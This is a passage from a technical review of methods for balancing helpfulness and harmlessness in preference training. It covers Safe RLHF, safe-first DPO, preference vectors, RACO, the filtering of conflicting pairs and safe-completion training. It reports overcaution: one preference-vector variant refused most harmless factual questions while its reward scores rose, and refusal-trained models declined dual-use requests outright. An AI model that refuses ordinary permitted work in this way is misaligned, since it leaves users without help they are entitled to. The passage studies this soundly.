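Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison with three Alpaca models built on successive generations of Llama. They used ordinary RLHF for single preferences and Safe RLHF for dual ones. The table shows each trained model's win rate, in percent, against the Alpaca model it started from.

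| Starting model | Criterion | BeaverTails, dual | PKU-SafeRLHF, single | PKU-SafeRLHF, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | Helpfulness | 76.8 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| Alpaca1 | Harmlessness | 83.7 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| Alpaca2 | Helpfulness | 78.7 | 84.3 | 87.4 |
| Alpaca2 | Harmlessness | 63.8 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Alpaca3 | Helpfulness | 74.9 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Alpaca3 | Harmlessness | 77.1 | 86.8 | 92.5 |

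On PKU-SafeRLHF, dual preferences did better than single ones in all six rows. They led by an average of 4.8 percentage points on helpfulness and 3.8 on harmlessness, though the harmlessness gain on Alpaca1 was only 0.4 points. The single and dual labels covered the same pairs of answers, which rules out differences between the answers as an explanation. The gains could still come from the change of algorithm or from the extra safety labels that Safe RLHF uses.

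The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice between single and dual labels. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's single preferences beat their starting models more often than models trained on BeaverTails' dual preferences did, again in all six rows and by as much as 24.8 points.

Ji and colleagues also report that their models beat models trained on BeaverTails in 80.86–90.25% of direct comparisons on helpfulness and 86.50–92.33% on harmlessness. BeaverTails has dual preferences too, so these results compare datasets and are not evidence for dual preferences. Ji and colleagues compare single- and dual-preference models only indirectly, through their win rates against the untrained Alpaca models, which are weak opponents. They do not name the judge where they report the results.

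### The safe-first rule

A written rule can merge the helpfulness and harmlessness labels without asking an annotator to weigh them. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, use a simple rule of this kind in a baseline called "DPO-safe-first". If both answers are safe, the more helpful one is labeled as preferred; otherwise, the less harmful one is. DPO then trains on the merged label as if it were a single preference.

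The table applies the rule to each possible label pattern. As before, A is always the more helpful answer.

| A (more helpful) | B (less helpful) | Less harmful | Preferred under safe first | Judgement overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | A | A | None |
| Safe | Safe | B | A | Harmlessness |
| Safe | Unsafe | A | A | None |
| Unsafe | Safe | B | B | Helpfulness |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | A | A | None |
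| Unsafe | Unsafe | B | B | Helpfulness |

For the request about the neighbour's dog, the rule ranks the safe partial answer first, the bare refusal second and full help last, which is the order most people would want. For the phishing request, it selects the refusal that offers help with a legitimate website, as does the penalty on $\max(C,0)$ that Peng and colleagues proposed.

The rule is least useful when both answers are unsafe, as they may be in most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, because it then teaches the model to prefer an unsafe answer. Liang and colleagues do not make it entirely clear how they handled such pairs. They describe applying the harmlessness comparison to every pair with an unsafe answer, but the condition in their formula covers only pairs with at least one safe answer.

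The rule also ignores the size of any difference. A very useful answer that an annotator labels slightly unsafe ranks below even a bare refusal, and correcting that one label would reverse the ranking.

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, merge the labels into a graded target instead. As Liang and colleagues present the method, the target for how strongly the policy should favour A over B is proportional to

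$$\tfrac32 I(A)-\tfrac12 I(B)-\alpha,$$

where $I$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The target is highest when only A is safe, and lowest when only B is. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the target is positive for two safe answers and negative for two unsafe ones, so the policy learns to prefer the *less* helpful of two unsafe answers. That makes sense if a muddled set of instructions for a crime is better than a clear one. It goes wrong when the more helpful answer is also the less harmful, as with a clear tip for a petty theft and a muddled plan for a violent one.

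### Preference vectors: setting the balance after training

The main proposal of Liang and colleagues postpones the merging until training is over. They start with one base model and use DPO to make four separate versions of it. One learns to prefer the more helpful answers and another the less harmful ones. The other two learn from the same pairs with the labels swapped, so they become deliberately unhelpful and deliberately harmful. Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's gives a helpfulness vector, and the same subtraction for harm gives a harmlessness vector. The final model is

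$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_h\,(\theta_{h+}-\theta_{h-}) + \eta_s\,(\theta_{s+}-\theta_{s-}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters, and $\eta_h$ and $\eta_s$ set the strength of each vector.

Adding the vectors at different strengths changes the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in a few seconds, without retraining. On Llama-3.1-8B, Liang and colleagues tried five settings of each strength between −1 and 1, and the model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores moved smoothly in the intended directions. Negative settings reversed the effect. Safe first fixes the balance in the labels, so changing it requires a new rule and another training run. On the same hardware, one safe-first run took about an hour, training the four models for the vectors took about four hours, and Safe RLHF took 19 hours.

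Both methods use PKU-SafeRLHF as training data. The next table compares them with both vector strengths set to 1. The first two scores come from the Beaver reward and cost models, and the last two are GPT-4o's ratings out of ten. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Base model | Method | Helpfulness (reward model) | Harmlessness (cost model) | Helpfulness (GPT-4o) | Harmlessness (GPT-4o) |
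|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe first | 0.893 | −0.168 | 5.343 | 6.368 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Vectors | 1.385 | 3.585 | 5.637 | 7.892 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe first | 0.718 | −0.445 | 5.598 | 6.530 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vectors | 2.003 | 3.250 | 6.092 | 8.043 |
| Mistral-7B | Safe first | 0.381 | −0.472 | 4.898 | 6.306 |
| Mistral-7B | Vectors | 1.342 | 2.465 | 4.968 | 7.361 |

The vectors scored higher in all twelve comparisons, often by a wide margin on harmlessness. Safe first did slightly better on two other measures. Perspective API, Google's automatic toxicity scorer, rated its answers marginally less toxic on all three models. The 8B safe-first model also refused harmless questions less. GPT-4o scored answers to 817 factual questions from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal), and the safe-first model averaged 0.067, compared with 0.101 for the vectors.

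This tests merging more cleanly than the earlier experiments, since both methods use DPO and the same dataset, but the vectors change the base model more. On the 3B model, safe-first training raised the base model's helpfulness score by 0.6 and its harmlessness score by 2.1. Adding only the changes from the helpful and harmless models, without subtracting their opposites, raised the scores by 1.1 and 4.2. These gains are about twice as large, but they come from two training runs instead of one, so they could occur even if separate labels had no advantage. The full vectors, from four runs, raised the scores by 1.1 and 5.9. A fairer test would enlarge the safe-first model's change by a similar factor.

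Vectors may also have less effect than safe first on conflicting pairs. To a first approximation, the two vectors reinforce each other on pairs whose labels agree and oppose each other on pairs whose labels conflict. If the vectors are applied at equal strength, much of what the model learned from a conflicting pair could cancel out, while safe first always favors one of the two labels. The published scores cannot confirm this because they are averages over all the test prompts.

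People also ranked the vectors' answers against those of three other methods, though not against safe first. The vectors' win rate for helpfulness was 77.5%, compared with 31.8% for Safe RLHF. For harmlessness, it was 52.2%, slightly below Safe RLHF's 55.0%. The questionnaire used only 100 questions, 50 for each criterion.

A variant in the same study is a good reason to distrust high average scores, because the model improved on both helpfulness and harmlessness while refusing most ordinary questions. When Liang and colleagues built the vectors from models trained by reinforcement learning instead of DPO, the 8B model's helpfulness score rose from 2.003 to 2.474 and its harmlessness score from 3.250 to 5.926. Its average refusal score on the harmless factual questions also rose, from 0.101 to 0.698.

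The reward and cost models probably missed this because they learned from the same dataset as the policies, in which a polite refusal is often a good answer. GPT-4o's ratings avoid that problem, but Liang and colleagues tested helpfulness on one set of 900 prompts and harmlessness on another 900, so a model can do well on both just by telling ordinary requests from dangerous ones.

### RACO's trade-offs on BeaverTails

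Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, keeps the two labels separate throughout training and lets the developer choose a weight for each. They tested it on BeaverTails with four models of about four billion parameters each, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. They compared it with a plain weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, which adjusts the weights of the losses during training. All three methods use separate labels, so the experiment compares ways of combining them and includes no model trained on merged labels.

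Chen and colleagues trained models with each method at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, then scored the results with the Beaver reward and cost models to estimate each method's Pareto front. They report a better overall trade-off for RACO on all four models. On two of them, base Qwen and instruction-tuned Gemma, they found that only RACO consistently avoided sacrificing one goal for the other. When harmlessness had most of the weight, models trained with RACO were slightly less harmless but much more helpful than those trained with the other methods.

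Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare answers produced with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, a setting at which a careless method might produce dangerous answers. The instructions for the comparison put harmlessness first. RACO beat both rivals on all four models, with win rates from 53.01% to 76.51%. At weights of 0.5 and 0.2, several of its win rates were below 50%.

The published rates are almost exact multiples of 1/166, so each probably comes from 166 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points. Four of the eight win rates at the 0.8 weight are between 53% and 55%, too close to 50% to count as clear wins. The other four are more convincing, at 63.86% or higher.

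One example from base Gemma at this weight shows the kind of difference the judge may have rewarded. A user plans to break the brakes on an annoying person's bike. The model trained with AMoPO replies that this is a great plan and suggests, among other things, making the brakes less effective. The model trained with RACO advises against it, notes that breaking someone's property is illegal, and recommends talking to the person or telling an adult. Chen and colleagues selected the example, so it does not show how often RACO does better on such requests.

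Their other main experiment reveals more about where the gains come from. It used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the two goals, and 60% of the pairs were conflicting. For each goal, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the policy preferred that goal's winner $y^+$ to its loser $y^-$ on 2,000 held-out pairs, using the average of

$$\sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big).$$

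On Qwen, RACO raised the averages for both goals, even with unequal weights. But on a conflicting pair, the winner for quality is the loser for conciseness. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the pair's two values always add up to 1, so any gain for one goal is an equal loss for the other. RACO's combined gain must therefore have come entirely from the pairs on which the goals agreed. The better average trade-off is still useful to a developer, but it cannot reflect an improvement in both goals on the conflicting pairs.

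The identity applies only to scores on fixed pairs. In the BeaverTails experiment, the models wrote new answers, which could in principle be better on both criteria than any in the data. Checking this would require separate results for the prompts with conflicting labels, but the published fronts average over all prompts.

### Training on one goal after the other

Developers often train a model on one goal and then add another. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (June 2026) tests what happens to the earlier goal. The study used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on helpfulness and harmlessness in both orders, with up to 9,000 preference pairs for each goal. It updated only added parameters, which made up about 1% of the total.

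The study measured the share of 1,000 held-out pairs on which training had strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer. A result of 50% means no overall change from the original model. The model wrote no answers in this test. Each cell shows the percentage after the first and second stages of training.

| Dataset | Training order | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0 → 61.4 | 38.1 → 57.8 |
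| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 41.1 → 59.7 | 66.1 → 55.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 95.6 → 95.9 | 51.4 → 58.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 73.5 → 95.4 | 67.3 → 57.4 |

On HH-RLHF, the model kept about two-thirds of its harmlessness gain after helpfulness training, but only about a third of its helpfulness gain after harmlessness training. The figures below 50% after the first stage match the below-chance scores of Bai and colleagues' single-purpose preference models.

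On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness did not fall when helpfulness training came second. The study attributes this to a much stronger training signal, since many of the dataset's harmlessness pairs set a refusal-style answer against a clearly unsafe one. Helpfulness fell by 9.9 points when harmlessness training came second. The order made little difference to the final model, which ended at about 95% or 96% for harmlessness and 57% or 59% for helpfulness, compared with 67.3% for helpfulness after training on helpfulness alone.

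The drop in helpfulness is also easy to miss. The share of correct pairs fell from 67.3% to 57.4%, but the average strength of the model's preference for the more helpful answer roughly doubled, from 0.622 to 1.230, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others.

Opposed gradients do not seem to explain these losses. In all eight of the study's runs, including those on two datasets without a harmlessness goal, the gradients of the old and new goals were almost at right angles, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. RACO's conflict correction would therefore have had little to correct. The measurements covered only the added parameters and a few training steps, so they could have missed some conflict.

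The choice of pairs probably matters more. Training on helpfulness alone raised harmlessness to 73.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and most of the answers preferred for helpfulness were benign. This suggests that the two goals largely agreed in the selected pairs. Neither these pairs nor the HH-RLHF training sets included any with exactly reversed labels, so the study did not test training on conflicting pairs.

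## Training experiments that remove, keep or replace conflicting pairs

Researchers who have trained models on conflicting pairs disagree about whether the pairs are useful. Three groups argue that they damage training, and that developers should filter them out or write better answers to replace them. But Vu and colleagues report that excluding conflicting pairs produced worse models in every setting they tried.

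### Filtering out disagreement

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, call a pair consistent if its preferred answer scores higher on every objective. They trained a Llama 3 model for harmlessness, then for helpfulness on all the UltraFeedback pairs, only the consistent ones or only the inconsistent ones. In the table, the harmless rate is the percentage of answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that a safety classifier rated safe. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers more helpful than those of the model before either stage of training.

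| Pairs used for helpfulness training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (harmlessness training only) | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| All | 56.53 | 72.29 |
| Inconsistent only | 43.12 | 74.12 |
| Consistent only | 90.96 | 43.35 |

Training on the consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but produced only about a fifth of the helpfulness gain, which Xu and colleagues suggest may be due to the smaller amount of data. Training on the inconsistent pairs reduced harmlessness, as expected, because this stage used only the helpfulness labels. The model therefore learned to prefer the more helpful answer even when it was also the more harmful one. The experiment is a good argument against training on only one of the two labels, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of conflicting pairs when both labels are used.

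The theoretical argument concerns MODPO, a version of DPO that adds a second objective's reward to the loss. For a pair labeled on objective 1, MODPO multiplies the usual update by

$$\sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)+\tfrac{w_2}{w_1}\big[r_2(x,y_w)-r_2(x,y_l)\big]\Big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward implied by the policy, $r_2$ is the reward for objective 2, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights. Suppose the policy has no preference yet and the weights are equal. If the preferred answer leads by 2 on objective 2, the factor is 0.88. If it trails by 2, the factor is 0.12. Objective 2 therefore strengthens the update on consistent pairs and weakens it on the others, and Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, an extended version of the work, prove that it reinforces objective 1 only on consistent pairs. They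 conclude that consistent data ensures improvement on every objective. The proof covers one update on one pair, however, and doesn't show how the trained model will answer new prompts.

Because filtering alone cost so much helpfulness, they built a method that finds a substitute for each discarded pair:

1. Sample eight new answers to every prompt and add the two original ones.
2. Score all ten on each objective with reward models.
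3. Discard every pairing in which the objectives favour different answers.
4. From the remaining pairings, keep the one with the largest gap, measured on the current objective when training on one goal at a time and on the weighted sum when training on all of them together.

When trained for both goals together on a mixture of PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback prompts, the model reached a harmless rate of 96.34% and a win rate of 77.01%, compared with 56.15% and 71.05% when trained on the original pairs. The main result is a 23.07-point rise in the average of the two measures, but most of that came from the new answers and the scoring. A baseline that took the pair with the largest weighted gap, consistent or not, reached 94.03% and 70.06%. Adding the consistency rule raised the harmless rate by 2.3 points and the win rate by 7.0. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts alone, it raised them by 3.6 and 4.6.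 This comparison is the cleanest evidence for filtering, because the two methods differ only in step 3.

Xu and colleagues also tested putting some conflicting pairs back. In the version that trains on one goal after the other, adding 10% of mildly inconsistent pairs raised the win rate from 71.13% to 73.04% and lowered the harmless rate from 84.42% to 82.11%. Adding 20% brought the win rate to 74.28% and the harmless rate to 75.00%. They propose keeping selected inconsistent pairs for prompts where the goals openly conflict.

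### Filtering by the strength of agreement

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, take a harder line. They work with datasets in which each pair has one label for one aspect of quality, such as truthfulness. For each aspect they train a small reward model, corrected for the tendency to favour long answers. These models then estimate how the *other* aspects would have judged each pair. If $k$ is the labeled aspect and $\Delta\tilde r_{k'}$ is the preferred answer's estimated lead on another aspect $k'$, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the pair's preference divergence is

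$$\mathrm{PD}(z) = -\sum_{k'\neq k}\Delta\tilde r_{k'}(z).$$

If a pair's preferred answer leads by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on three other aspects, the pair has a divergence of −1.5. If the preferred answer trails by the same amounts, the divergence is +1.5. The method keeps the pairs with the most negative divergences and trains on them with ordinary DPO.

Llama-3.1-8B trained on 30% of UltraFeedback chosen this way won 21.00% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following. It won 15.18% when trained on all of the data and 14.72% when trained on a random 30%. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of conflicts from 10% to 30%, the win rate fell to 13.40% with all of the data but was still 20.40% with their selection. Training on the pairs with the highest divergence left the model worse than it had been before any preference training, which is their strongest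 evidence that some conflicts harm the model.

The selection removes conflicts and also favours pairs on which every aspect clearly agrees. An experiment on data from Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping service, helps separate the two effects. On a scale where 1 means parity with the starting model, models trained on the highest-divergence pairs scored between 0.48 and 0.93, depending on how many pairs were used. Those trained on pairs from the middle of the ranking scored 1.32 to 1.37, about the same as the 1.33 from the full dataset, and those trained on the pairs with the most negative divergence scored 1.43 to 1.53. Avoiding the highest-divergence pairs kept models from becoming worse than the starting model, but beating the full dataset seems to have required clear agreement as well.

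None of these aspects is harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues attribute the conflicts they study mainly to poor data quality rather than inherent trade-offs. If truthfulness, honesty and instruction following are all supposed to favour the better answer, a label that contradicts the others is probably a mistake. That inference fails when a user asks for help drugging a neighbour's dog, because a careful annotator judging helpfulness should prefer full help and one judging harmlessness should prefer a refusal.

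### Writing an answer that beats both

Li and colleagues drew subsets of equal size from BeaverTails and HelpSteer in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on them with MODPO and with DPO soups, a method that trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters. The Pareto fronts fell as the share of conflicts rose. At 90%, the averaged models scored close to the model from before this training.

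This test is better controlled than the comparison on UltraFeedback because its subsets are equal. But averaging parameters, like adding preference vectors at equal strength, may cancel much of what a model learns from the conflicting pairs. With nine in ten pairs conflicting, the averaged model would be near its starting point even if every label were correct.

Removing conflicts also had a cost. With fewer of them in the data, changing the weights moved the models over a narrower range, so a developer who wanted an especially cautious assistant had less room to get one. For this reason, and because more than half of BeaverTails would disappear, Li and colleagues reject simple deletion. Their method, SIPO, looks for an answer better than both originals:

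1. Train a separate model for each objective with DPO.
2. Generate new answers to the prompts of conflicting pairs by combining the models' predictions for each next word in various proportions.
3. Prompt the combined models to criticise each new answer from the standpoint of every objective, and then to rewrite it.
4. Keep a rewritten answer only if the models' implied rewards put it above both originals on every objective and on several mixtures of them.
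5. Train each model to prefer the new answer to both originals.

On BeaverTails, SIPO improved the helpfulness reward by 2.1 and the harmlessness reward by 3.0 on average. Dropping the check in step 4 hurt results more than dropping the rewriting in step 3. Two further tests suggest that the gain comes from resolving conflicts. Retraining on the original conflicting labels, without the new answers, gave the worst results of any variant. SIPO also brought no improvement when Li and colleagues applied it to pairs without conflicts.

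The replacements did not quite meet the standard set for them, though. Outside reward models rated them far less harmful than the originals on BeaverTails, but 0.4 points less helpful on average than the answers originally preferred for helpfulness. The same models wrote the new answers and judged them in step 4, which may have let some weaker answers through. The lower helpfulness would also be expected if part of the conflict lies in the request itself.

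### Paying for labels on conflicting pairs

Vu and colleagues came to conflicts through a different problem, the cost of annotation. Their method, OGC-DPO, decides which labels are worth buying. In each of six rounds, the current model writes three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. The budget is 300 labels per round, and a label covers one pair on one objective, so a pair can end up with a helpfulness label, a harmlessness label or both. The first round's labels are random. After that, the method repeatedly buys the label with the highest score

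$$u_k(z)=|q(z)-p_k(z)|\;\sqrt{\phi(z)^{\top}V_k^{-1}\phi(z)}.$$

The first factor is the gap between the policy's preference $q$ on pair $z$ and the annotators' preference $p_k$ on objective $k$. This gap controls the training signal, and the method has to estimate it. The second factor measures novelty. The vector $\phi$ is the direction in which the label would move the policy, compressed and scaled to length one, and the matrix $V_k$ records the directions already covered for objective $k$. With nothing yet covered, a gap of 0.4 gives a score of 0.4. After ten labels with the same gap and direction, the score drops to 0.25, so a pair with the same gap but a new direction ranks higher.

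The score has no term for conflict, but its first factor tends to stay large for conflicting pairs, which helps explain why they made up 50–60% of the pairs chosen on PKU-SafeRLHF. The policy is then trained on each round's labels using the clipped gradient method of Chen and colleagues, with equal weights on the objectives.

The comparison covered three models and three datasets, and each method had 1,800 labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, OGC-DPO had the highest average reward with all three models. Two earlier methods for choosing labels, ActiveDPO and APO, did worse than random choice. The table compares OGC-DPO with random choice. The average covers only two objectives, so the score on the stronger one can be calculated from the average and the score on the weaker one.

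| Model | Labels chosen by | Average reward | Weaker objective | Stronger objective | Win rate against initial model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Random | 9.37 | 5.43 | 13.31 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | OGC-DPO | 10.72 | 6.74 | 14.70 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Random | 8.27 | 3.79 | 12.75 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | OGC-DPO | 8.71 | 7.66 | 9.76 | 76.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Random | 9.42 | 8.54 | 10.30 | 58.7 |
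| Gemma-3-4B | OGC-DPO | 9.66 | 9.13 | 10.19 | 59.3 |

OGC-DPO appears to improve on random labels for both goals only with Qwen. With Llama, it scored 3.9 points higher than random labels on the weaker goal but 3.0 points lower on the stronger one. That may well be a good trade, judging by GPT-4o's win rates.

To test whether conflicting pairs are useful, Vu and colleagues ran a variant that skipped every pair whose reward differences had opposite signs and used the same budget on the rest. Average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with the largest drops for Qwen and Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF.

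There were losses in all nine comparisons, but six of them rest on very weak labels. The simulated annotators' label probabilities depend on raw reward scores. For UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, those scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, so even large differences in quality produce probabilities near one half. For example, when asked whether a banana or a cabbage is clothing, one model answered that a banana is. That answer's truthfulness score was 0.67 below that of a correct answer, so a simulated annotator would favour the correct answer only about 66% of the time. For most pairs, the label would be close to random. OGC-DPO therefore beats random choice on these two datasets by only 0.09 to 0.65 points on a 100-point scale. The evidence for keeping conflicts comes mainly from PKU-SafeRLHF, where score gaps of several points make the labels much more reliable.

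### Whether the findings really clash

Vu and colleagues describe the earlier work as treating all conflicts as harmful. That description best fits Zhang and colleagues, who were studying label quality. Simulated annotators cannot misread an answer or apply the wrong guideline, so experiments that use them provide little evidence on whether to filter human mistakes. In BeaverTails, where by a rough estimate a quarter of the recorded conflicts are errors, some filtering could help even if real conflicts are valuable.

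The effect of a conflicting pair also depends on how the method combines labels. A pair with only a helpfulness label teaches the model to accept harm. If the pair has both labels, and they are equally clear and equally weighted, the two updates roughly cancel. A pair is more useful when one judgement is much clearer than the other. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer an answer for helpfulness and 40% prefer it for harmlessness. With equal weights on the two DPO losses, the policy settles at a preference of about 70% for that answer. This pair counts as a conflict under the sign rule, and the exclusion test would discard it. Vu and colleagues don't report how many of their conflicting pairs received one label and how many received both. Those counts would help to explain where the benefit came from.

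The results of their exclusion test and of the consistency rule in Xu and colleagues' experiments come closest to a direct contradiction. Both used new answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, but filtering helped in one and hurt in the other. The most likely reason is a difference in what replaced the discarded pairs.

In the example of the neighbour's dog, a filter leaves only the pair that compares the safe partial answer with the bare refusal. The model learns to be more useful when it declines, but no remaining pair trains it not to name the sedative. A larger pool might include a callous answer with the wrong dose, which is both less helpful and more harmful than the partial answer. Pairing those two would train the model not to name the sedative, and helpfulness and harmlessness would both favour the partial answer.

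Xu and colleagues had ten answers per prompt in which to find a consistent pair, where one answer is both more helpful and less harmful than the other. The exclusion test had three. If the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings were unrelated, three answers would include no consistent pair one time in six, while ten would almost always include one. When a prompt had no suitable pair, the exclusion variant had to use its labels on other prompts, probably easier requests. It also had to skip pairs that its own score ranked highly. Its losses show that deleting conflicts hurts performance when the labeling budget is small. They are not evidence against replacing a conflicting pair with a good consistent one for the same prompt. Neither Vu and colleagues nor anyone else has compared that replacement with keeping both labels under otherwise equal conditions.

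Some of the difference may come from the measurements. In the exclusion test, the reward models that supplied the training labels also scored the finished policies, so a policy scores higher if it learns their mistakes. Vu and colleagues checked the main comparison independently with GPT-4o, but they report the exclusion test only in average reward. That average adds raw helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and it can rise when an already safe refusal becomes slightly safer. The error margins cover three evaluation seeds, not repeated training runs.

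Reward models may be least reliable on comparisons where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained only on harmlessness did best overall, except on tasks where an appropriate answer should beat a refusal. Those trained on both goals often did worse than those trained on one. This second finding is a concern for the simultaneous experiments of Xu and colleagues, which used one model to score every objective, although a separate classifier and GPT-4o judged the results. All four groups used models with three to nine billion parameters, and a larger model might be better at learning from conflicting labels which requests call for caution.

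### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would start from one pool of prompts with about ten new answers each, and several human annotators would judge every pair on both criteria. The same model would then train on four versions of the data, with the same number of labels in each:

| Version | Treatment of conflicting pairs |
|---|---|
| Keep | Leave them in, with both labels |
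| Delete | Remove them and fill the gap with consistent pairs from other prompts |
| Replace | Use a consistent pair from the same prompt instead |
| Control | Keep them, but remove equally many consistent pairs with similar score gaps and fill the gap as in Delete |

Each version of the dataset would need several training runs with separate losses for the helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and several with a single merged label, because the effect of a conflict depends on how the training method combines the labels. Independent judges would then compare the models on held-out conflict prompts and on ordinary prompts, counting dangerous help and needless refusals separately.

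If conflicts are mostly noise, Delete should beat Keep, and its advantage should shrink once majority votes have corrected the labels. If conflicting pairs carry information that other pairs lack, Keep should beat both Delete and Replace when the losses are separate, especially on the conflict prompts. The existing results suggest a third outcome, in which Replace does at least as well as Keep and both beat Delete. That would mean the deleted pairs were useful mainly as training on difficult requests, which developers could get from consistent pairs wherever a good enough answer exists.

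## Evidence on answers that are both safe and useful

If some model can write an answer that is safe and still helps the user, the conflict lies in the available answers rather than in the request. The best evidence that many conflicts are avoidable comes from OpenAI, which in 2025 changed what its safety training rewards.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to fully answer requests it judges safe and decline those it judges unsafe. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this works for openly malicious requests but not for dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear and the answer could serve good or bad purposes. Dual-use prompts differ from conflict prompts because researchers identify dual-use prompts from the request alone, without comparing answers.

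OpenAI's main example is a request for technical details on igniting a firework composition from a distance. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's shorter account for general readers, points out that the user might be preparing a Fourth of July display or building explosives. The refusal-trained model o3 gave a full specification when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when asked more bluntly for the same information. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the safe-completion method, withheld the details even when the request sounded innocent. It referred the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

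OpenAI calls the new method safe-completion training. In its first stage, a model reads each request together with a written safety policy and picks one of three responses: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. A judge model removes unsafe answers, and the developers train on the rest without showing the policy. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

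$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The safety score $s$ runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance with it. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by helping indirectly with a well-explained refusal and relevant alternatives.

The request about the neighbour's dog shows how multiplying differs from adding. The scores in this table are invented.

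| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | Product | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Full help scores almost as high as the bare refusal under the average. Under the product, full help scores zero and the refusal scores very little, which creates a strong incentive to find the partial answer. Because $s$ cannot exceed 1, a fully compliant answer gains nothing from extra caution. The penalty on $\max(C,0)$ that Peng and colleagues proposed has the same property.

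The product can still reward mild violations. An answer with $h=1$ and $s=0.6$ earns 0.6, less than the partial answer but six times as much as the bare refusal. How well the reward discourages borderline answers therefore depends on how good the safe alternatives are.

### The controlled comparison

To compare refusal training with safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. They used a reasoning model to check whether each answer broke the policy and, if it did not, to rate its helpfulness from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice 2, partial help or useful alternatives 3, and a full answer 4. The table gives the change from refusal training to safe-completion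 training.

| Apparent intent | Safety | Helpfulness of safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Small gain |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point |

The gain on malicious requests is more than 1 point and the lowest possible score is 1, so the new model's average is above 2. Some of its answers must therefore have included partial help or useful alternatives, not just politer refusals.

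These helpfulness averages exclude unsafe answers, which makes the refusal-trained model look less helpful than it was. If that model fully answers half the dual-use prompts and refuses the rest, its full answers may be excluded as unsafe, leaving mostly refusals in the average.

A human evaluation avoids this problem because it includes every answer. Between three and five reviewers compared the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%; the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe or borderline safe, compared with 87% for the other model, and gave the worst safety rating to a third fewer of its answers. On these prompts, the new training improved both helpfulness and safety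 on average.

The remaining failures were also milder. A grader without access to the policy rated the harm in both models' unsafe answers and placed fewer of the safe-completion model's in the moderate and high categories. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

OpenAI used the method in its GPT-5 models, and the reasoning version was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method. But that experiment replaced the whole safety-training procedure at once, so its results cannot separate the effect of the multiplied reward from that of the three response types. It also included no model trained on a weighted sum.

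### Does the prompt set a ceiling?

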